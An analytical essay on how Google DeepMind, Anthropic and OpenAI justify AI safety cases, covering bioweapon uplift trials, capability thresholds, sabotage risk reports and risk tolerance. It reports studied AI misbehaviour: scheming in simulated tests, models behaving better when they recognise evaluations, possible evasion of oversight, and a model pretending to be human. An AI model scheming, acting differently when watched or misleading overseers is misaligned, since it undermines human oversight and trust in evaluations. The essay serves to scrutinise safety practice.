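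The company can also accept such a model if it is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. The 2025 case did not address those tendencies, but there is now some evidence on them. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when the automated tester was set up to provoke them. Scheming-related reasoning was noticeably more common in Gemini 3 models than in Gemini 2.5. The models sometimes recognised that they were in a test and usually behaved better when they did, so these rates may underestimate misbehaviour in real use. Telling a test from real work also requires some of the situational awareness that the 2025 case relied on Gemini lacking.

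Outsiders may find later claims harder to check. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a commentary on a 2026 model, DeepMind gave only a short summary, saying that the model had improved on the tests for AI research and misalignment but was too inconsistent to reach the danger level. Six part-time reviewers could find the weak points in the 2025 case because DeepMind had published the argument and the tests. With only a summary, they could have done little more than decide whether to trust the company.

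## How Anthropic and OpenAI justify their modelling choices

Outside reviewers had to work out many of the assumptions in Google DeepMind's safety case for themselves. In November 2024, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, had proposed in *Declare and Justify* that regulators make developers list and justify every assumption behind an evaluation, with outside experts checking the justifications. They argue that if a developer cannot justify the assumptions, nobody should use the test results to draw conclusions about anything beyond the tests.

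For an existing system, they name three main assumptions: that the evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm, that a system failing the proxy tasks would also fail the dangerous ones, and that the evaluators have brought out everything the system can do. They add seven more for forecasts about future systems, including that warning signs will appear early enough to act on.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify the three main assumptions for misuse, because evaluators can hope to learn what human attackers know. They currently see no way to justify the same assumptions for a system acting on its own, which might notice routes to harm that people miss. They would halt development of high-risk systems unless the assumptions hold with very high probability.

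This requirement is stricter than a decision usually needs, because assessors can leave out a route to harm that could not change the verdict. It also makes a missing justification a reason to stop, without weighing the consequences of stopping. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a more flexible test, in which assessors justify the evidence they require by how severe an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and what the alternatives are. It adds that a completed checklist does not establish that the evidence supports the claim; a developer can list all its assumptions and still have poor reasons for them.

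### "We cannot rule it out"

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its public policy on catastrophic risk, ties safeguards to capability thresholds. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which make a model harder to misuse and harder to steal. The policy requires these protections for a model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 had reached this threshold but could not rule it out.

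According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, a model needs the stricter protections if it reaches the threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" it. The company therefore has to add the protections when its tests are too poor to settle the question. If protections were required only after someone had proved the danger, poor tests would favour release, because they seldom find anything.

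In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said that the company wanted to "bias towards caution" when it could not rule out that a model would help a novice terrorist. This caution makes sense because needless protections would use some computing power and block some legitimate requests, but Anthropic could remove them later, whereas nobody could undo a biological attack. If leaving out necessary protections is 100 times as harmful as adding needless ones, a company should add protections once the chance that the model needs them exceeds about 1%.

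Anthropic did not make that calculation in public. Its announcement contains no probability that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold and does not define "sufficiently far". Some of its reasons did not depend on how dangerous the model was. The company wanted the protections ready before it needed them, and it expected to improve them with practice.

A company that classifies a model at a higher level as a precaution still needs an inability argument about the next level up. Anthropic had to conclude that Opus 4 did not need the stricter ASL-4 protections, and it had to argue that the ASL-3 protections would work. A company can keep resolving its doubts by moving up a level only while a higher level exists and the company knows how to provide its safeguards.

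OpenAI used the same approach. As a precaution, it treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology in July 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity in February 2026, without having shown that either had crossed the threshold. The approach became harder to apply when evidence emerged that the later Astra model might be "Critical", because that is OpenAI's top level.

### What Anthropic assumed about attackers

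Anthropic disclosed part of its risk model for Opus 4, in which the attackers have roughly an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Making a weapon takes a lot of knowledge and skill, often fails, and frequently has at least one bottleneck step. The company concluded from talks with biosecurity experts that AI would contribute mostly by helping people repeatedly over a long period. It therefore did not design the new protections to block single, commonly available facts.

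Anthropic withheld the specific scenarios because it feared publishing them might encourage attacks. Barnett and Thiergart allow for this, provided outside experts can see the withheld material. Anthropic consulted experts at the consultancy Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, among others, but experts who help build a risk model are not well placed to review it independently.

Anthropic also listed some of what it did not know, such as how long someone would need access to the model to benefit from it and how many potential attackers there are. These admissions are useful because either factor could reverse a decision. If there were ten times as many potential attackers, an amount of help that was acceptable for each of them could become unacceptable overall. The company said it would keep reassessing these factors, but did not say what values it had assumed.

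### A limit of 2.8

One of the tests behind the Opus 4 decision had a numerical limit. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Deloitte, which had advised on the risk model, graded the plans. The institute checked seven companies and listed such a trial only for Anthropic.

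*Claude 4*, an online primer, reports that the control group scored 25% and the group with Opus 4 scored 63% (each ±13 percentage points), an uplift of 2.53 times. This was below Anthropic's acceptable limit of 2.8 times, but the company judged it too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3.

Anthropic was right not to rely on Opus 4's pass. If the two margins of error are independent, they imply an uplift of about 1.4 to 4.4 times, a range that extends well above the limit. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 showed an uplift of 1.70 times, and Anthropic released it without the new protections. If its scores varied as much, the same arithmetic gives a range of about 0.9 to 3.1 times, which also crosses the limit. This trial alone therefore could not justify treating the two models differently, but Anthropic had other grounds, including Opus 4's stronger results on virus acquisition tasks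 and more worrying behaviour in sessions with experts.

The limit also depends on how well people do without AI. *Claude 4 You*, a commentary on the release, points out that a fivefold uplift from a score of 25% would be 125%, which is impossible. It quotes a reply that this measure is "a bit weird in the way it caps out" and that the company measures uplift in several ways. The limit of 2.8 has the same flaw. If the control group had scored 36% or more, every possible model would have passed, even one that helped everyone write a perfect plan.

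A ratio is therefore a poor way to express this limit. Anthropic could instead have set a maximum score for plans written with the model, or a maximum number of people whose plans experts judged workable. It would still have needed to justify either limit, for example by estimating how many more attacks would follow.

The trial also does not match Anthropic's own risk model well. If AI helps mostly through repeated use over a long period, a two-day exercise leaves out much of that help and so understates the danger. But testing only a written plan overstates the danger, because it leaves out the laboratory work, in which novices with mid-2025 models did little better than novices without them. These two errors may not cancel out. Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked more generally whether such evaluations measure the danger of amateurs developing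 bioweapons.

### One threshold reached, the next one not

By September 2026 Anthropic was no longer testing mainly for help to novices. It distinguishes CB-1, the ability to help people make known chemical or biological weapons, from CB-2, which concerns novel ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

Anthropic's negative finding for Opus 5.5 rests largely on a comparison with the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1. The two models differed only modestly across Anthropic's evaluations, and Opus 5.5 did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says these weaknesses limit the model's ability to replace scarce human experts. It had defined CB-2 for Mythos 5.1 as functionally replacing rare expert talent, which it regards as the limiting factor in developing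 novel weapons.

The company had reached the same verdict on three other models that year.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Why Anthropic judged that it had not reached CB-2, or how sure it was |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | June | "A much less clear judgment" than for earlier models |
| Opus 5 | July | Its risk did not exceed that of Mythos 5 |
| Mythos 5.1 | September | Held "with some uncertainty" |
| Opus 5.5 | September | Modest differences from Mythos 5.1, and several of the same weaknesses |

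Comparing a new model with an old one saves work and is reasonable if the old verdict is sound. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator Zvi accepts this reasoning for the July model, as long as Anthropic has confirmed that its lower price and higher speed make no difference. Both could matter to an attacker. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Opus 5.5 costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical work, so the same money buys about 1.7 times as much use. The saving probably matters less to the well-funded teams that CB-2 concerns than it would to amateurs.

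When a new model is judged by comparison with an older one, any doubt about the older model's verdict also carries over. According to *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of the June system card, Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, although it had not reached CB-2. By Anthropic's July account, the verdict on Opus 5 relied on this uncertain verdict on Mythos 5. Small differences between models can also add up. If each new model were 10% more capable than the one before, and Anthropic compared each only with its predecessor, the third new model would be about 33% more capable than the original, though no comparison would have shown a large change. Testing every new model against a fixed standard would keep such a gradual increase from going unnoticed.

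Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, so "not CB-2" may mean something different in September than it did in June.

### Whether the weaknesses are disqualifying

A model's weaknesses support the argument only if the model would have to overcome them before a team could develop a novel weapon with its help. This is Barnett and Thiergart's second assumption, that a system which fails the proxy could not succeed at the real task.

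*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the published evidence on Mythos 5.1, notes that the model failed to provide strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. These failings would be serious if the model had to replace an expert, but they matter less if it assists one, because the expert can supply the judgement and use the model for everything else. If a model could help a few experts do the work of many, it might increase the danger considerably without replacing anyone.

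Some weaknesses may also be easier to fix than others. Zvi reports that Anthropic rated Opus 5 below Mythos 5 partly because Opus 5 habitually checked its own work unproductively and tended to over-engineer. Users might correct such habits with better instructions or software. A developer would have to show that the habits persisted after serious attempts to correct them before counting them as disqualifying.

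The outside reviewers agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably fell short of CB-2, but they thought the evidence was thin. Most of it came from the judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts, and only three of them assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. Three experts provide little more evidence than one if they share a blind spot, perhaps because they trained in the same speciality.

They also questioned one automated test, in which the model analysed and designed RNA sequences. People could spend two to three hours on it. The model had a graphics processor, up to two hours of tool use and a million tokens (fragments of text), which the reviewers priced at $50. They estimated that the people received two to ten times as many resources, and recommended giving the model more or publishing how its score changed with computation.

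The second recommendation is better, because spending equal amounts on people and models would not settle the matter either when the relevant budget is the attacker's. A well-funded team seeking a novel weapon would be unlikely to stop at $50, so the evaluators need to know whether the score was still rising when the test's budget ran out.

Anthropic had not disclosed any outside assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological risks, although it had given third parties a similar version of the model to test for other dangers. The reviewers found this highly concerning because so much depended on subjective judgements. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic names METR and Frontier Design among its outside testers, but in the system card's summary it cites outside confirmation for its finding on AI research and not for its finding on weapons.

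In that finding on AI research, Anthropic says its measures do not show that AI has caused a sustained doubling of the pace of development. A specific multiple is easier to dispute than a word like "dramatic", but Anthropic can only estimate it, because nobody can observe how fast the company would have progressed without AI.

### Arguing that a model will not sabotage its developer

Anthropic has come closest to Barnett and Thiergart's proposal in its reports on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a misaligned model takes on its own initiative. It finished the first, the *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4, in October 2025, and published it with reviews it had commissioned from an internal team and from METR. Opus 4 had not reached the threshold that would have required such a report, so no decision under the company's policy depended on it. Anthropic stated this at the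 start, whereas readers of DeepMind's case could not tell whether that case had supported a real decision.

The August 2026 report sets out the argument as eight numbered claims. They include:

- that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities;
- that severe misalignment which affects all of a model's behaviour, and which the company has not noticed, is very unlikely;
- that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from other kinds of misalignment;
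- that the company's account of the possible threats is sufficient.

DeepMind relied on inability alone. Anthropic also argues from what its models tend to do and what would stop them, so the whole case need not fail if a model turns out to be stealthier than the company thought. The last claim in the list addresses completeness, which many safety cases pass over. Goemans and colleagues assumed parts of their template's completeness, while Anthropic argues for it explicitly. Barnett and Thiergart would doubt that anyone can yet defend this claim for a system acting on its own.

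The report combines four kinds of evidence for its claim about unnoticed misalignment. Anthropic concludes that such misalignment is "unlikely" from its experience with earlier models and from tests of the current models' behaviour. It concludes only that it is "somewhat unlikely" from experiments with training designed to produce misalignment and from an examination of how it trained the current models. Together, the four are supposed to make it "very unlikely".

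Suppose, with invented figures, that someone starts with even odds that a model is misaligned, and takes "unlikely" to mean a 20% chance and "somewhat unlikely" to mean 35%. If the four kinds of evidence are independent, they reduce the chance of misalignment to about 2%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all four are worthless for the same reason, perhaps because a misaligned model would behave well whenever it might be observed. The chance of misalignment is then about 7%, mostly because of the possible shared flaw.

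Anthropic lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often, and have stronger covert capabilities, than it believes. The first limitation could weaken several claims at once, because Anthropic relies on models' behaviour to judge both what they can do and what they tend to do. Listing it satisfies half of Barnett and Thiergart's proposal. To satisfy the other half, Anthropic would have to show that its conclusion still holds if models do recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

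The report also contains a review by Claude, Anthropic's AI system. An AI reviewer may well find mistakes in the reasoning, which people can then check. Its approval is much weaker evidence, because a misaligned model would have a reason to approve.

### Fewer fixed thresholds

These reports have become more important since Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to *RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary, the new version puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on overall assessments of risk. Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering a small number of catastrophic risks.

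The change makes sense because an overall assessment can include the number of attackers, the price of the model and the strength of the safeguards, which a capability threshold leaves out. Some tests have also stopped being informative. According to the summary, Claude Mythos Preview, the first model evaluated under the new policy, achieved top scores on many of them, so the company had to rely on judgement. Zvi complains that the autonomy tests have the same problem and that he sees no sign of Anthropic replacing them.

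An overall assessment gives outsiders less to check than a threshold, which commits the company to a particular response even if it is vague. The assessment ends in a label, which can change. In July 2026 Anthropic rated the overall alignment risk for Opus 5 as "very low". In September, citing its August report, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Without numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the risk had doubled or risen a hundredfold.

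Version 3.0 also made the company's commitment to pause depend partly on what its competitors are doing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found similar reasoning in earlier Anthropic and OpenAI policies, whose "marginal risk" clauses let each company judge its safeguards partly by what other companies do. Anthropic reasoned that if a competitor had already released a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, its own release would add little risk.

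This modelling choice about what to compare a release with can be correct, because a model adds little danger if attackers can already get equivalent help elsewhere. It becomes a problem when every company makes the same comparison. Suppose ten companies each add a 0.3% annual chance of catastrophe. Each can say that it adds only a ninth of the risk the other nine already impose, yet together they impose about 3% a year. Stelling and colleagues warn that such clauses could lead companies to weaken their standards collectively. A limit on the total risk from all companies would prevent this, but no single company can enforce one.

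### The scope of OpenAI's documents

In addition to its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit the laws of California and the European Union. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", those it uses internally, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight. The September 2026 guidelines on safety cases for training fill part of the gap by covering the period before release, but they let a training run continue with documentation that falls short of a full safety case.

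OpenAI also simplifies by testing one version of a model in place of another. Zvi's *GPT 5.5* says that GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 but uses far more computation, and that OpenAI tests Pro separately only where it sees a particular reason to. He thinks this is fine in most cases. For a dangerous capability, it depends on whether extra computation raises the score. In tests of Astra on puzzle games, the effect of more reasoning ranged from slight to very large, depending on the software. OpenAI could justify the substitution by testing both versions on a sample of the most worrying tasks.

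In another example Zvi gives from the same release, GPT-5.5 did worse than its predecessor on some measures of honesty, such as whether it pretends to be human. OpenAI suggested that errors in the test might explain this and planned to investigate. Zvi argues that developers should assume the worst until they have investigated. His rule would stop them from looking for flaws only in tests whose results they dislike. Like "we cannot rule it out", it puts the burden of proof on the developer.

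### Risk tolerance without a probability

Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from older high-risk industries. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%, while the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

The scores were especially low for risk tolerance. No company stated the highest probability it would accept for a harm of a given severity, or described a process for setting such a limit. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but did not say what chance of such a harm it would accept. That definition covers both a one-in-ten and a one-in-a-million chance of killing thousands of people, although the two call for very different amounts of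 evidence.

No company fully showed that the safeguards it required at each threshold would keep the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI scored 25% on this criterion. Numbers were rare throughout, but OpenAI gave one for AI that speeds up its own development. Its threshold was progress equal to a generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

These scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may do more than it has promised. They also predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. The scoring involves judgement, and the criteria come from an earlier paper led by one of the scorers, so a different group might have weighted the criteria differently. But the absence of any stated probability does not depend on the weights.

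Some of the gap may reflect a lack of methods, since even the best existing practices would have scored only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk, against 75% for governance. That would excuse a company for being unable to calculate its risk precisely, but not for leaving out the limit, because it can decide what chance of killing thousands of people it is willing to impose before it knows how to measure that chance.
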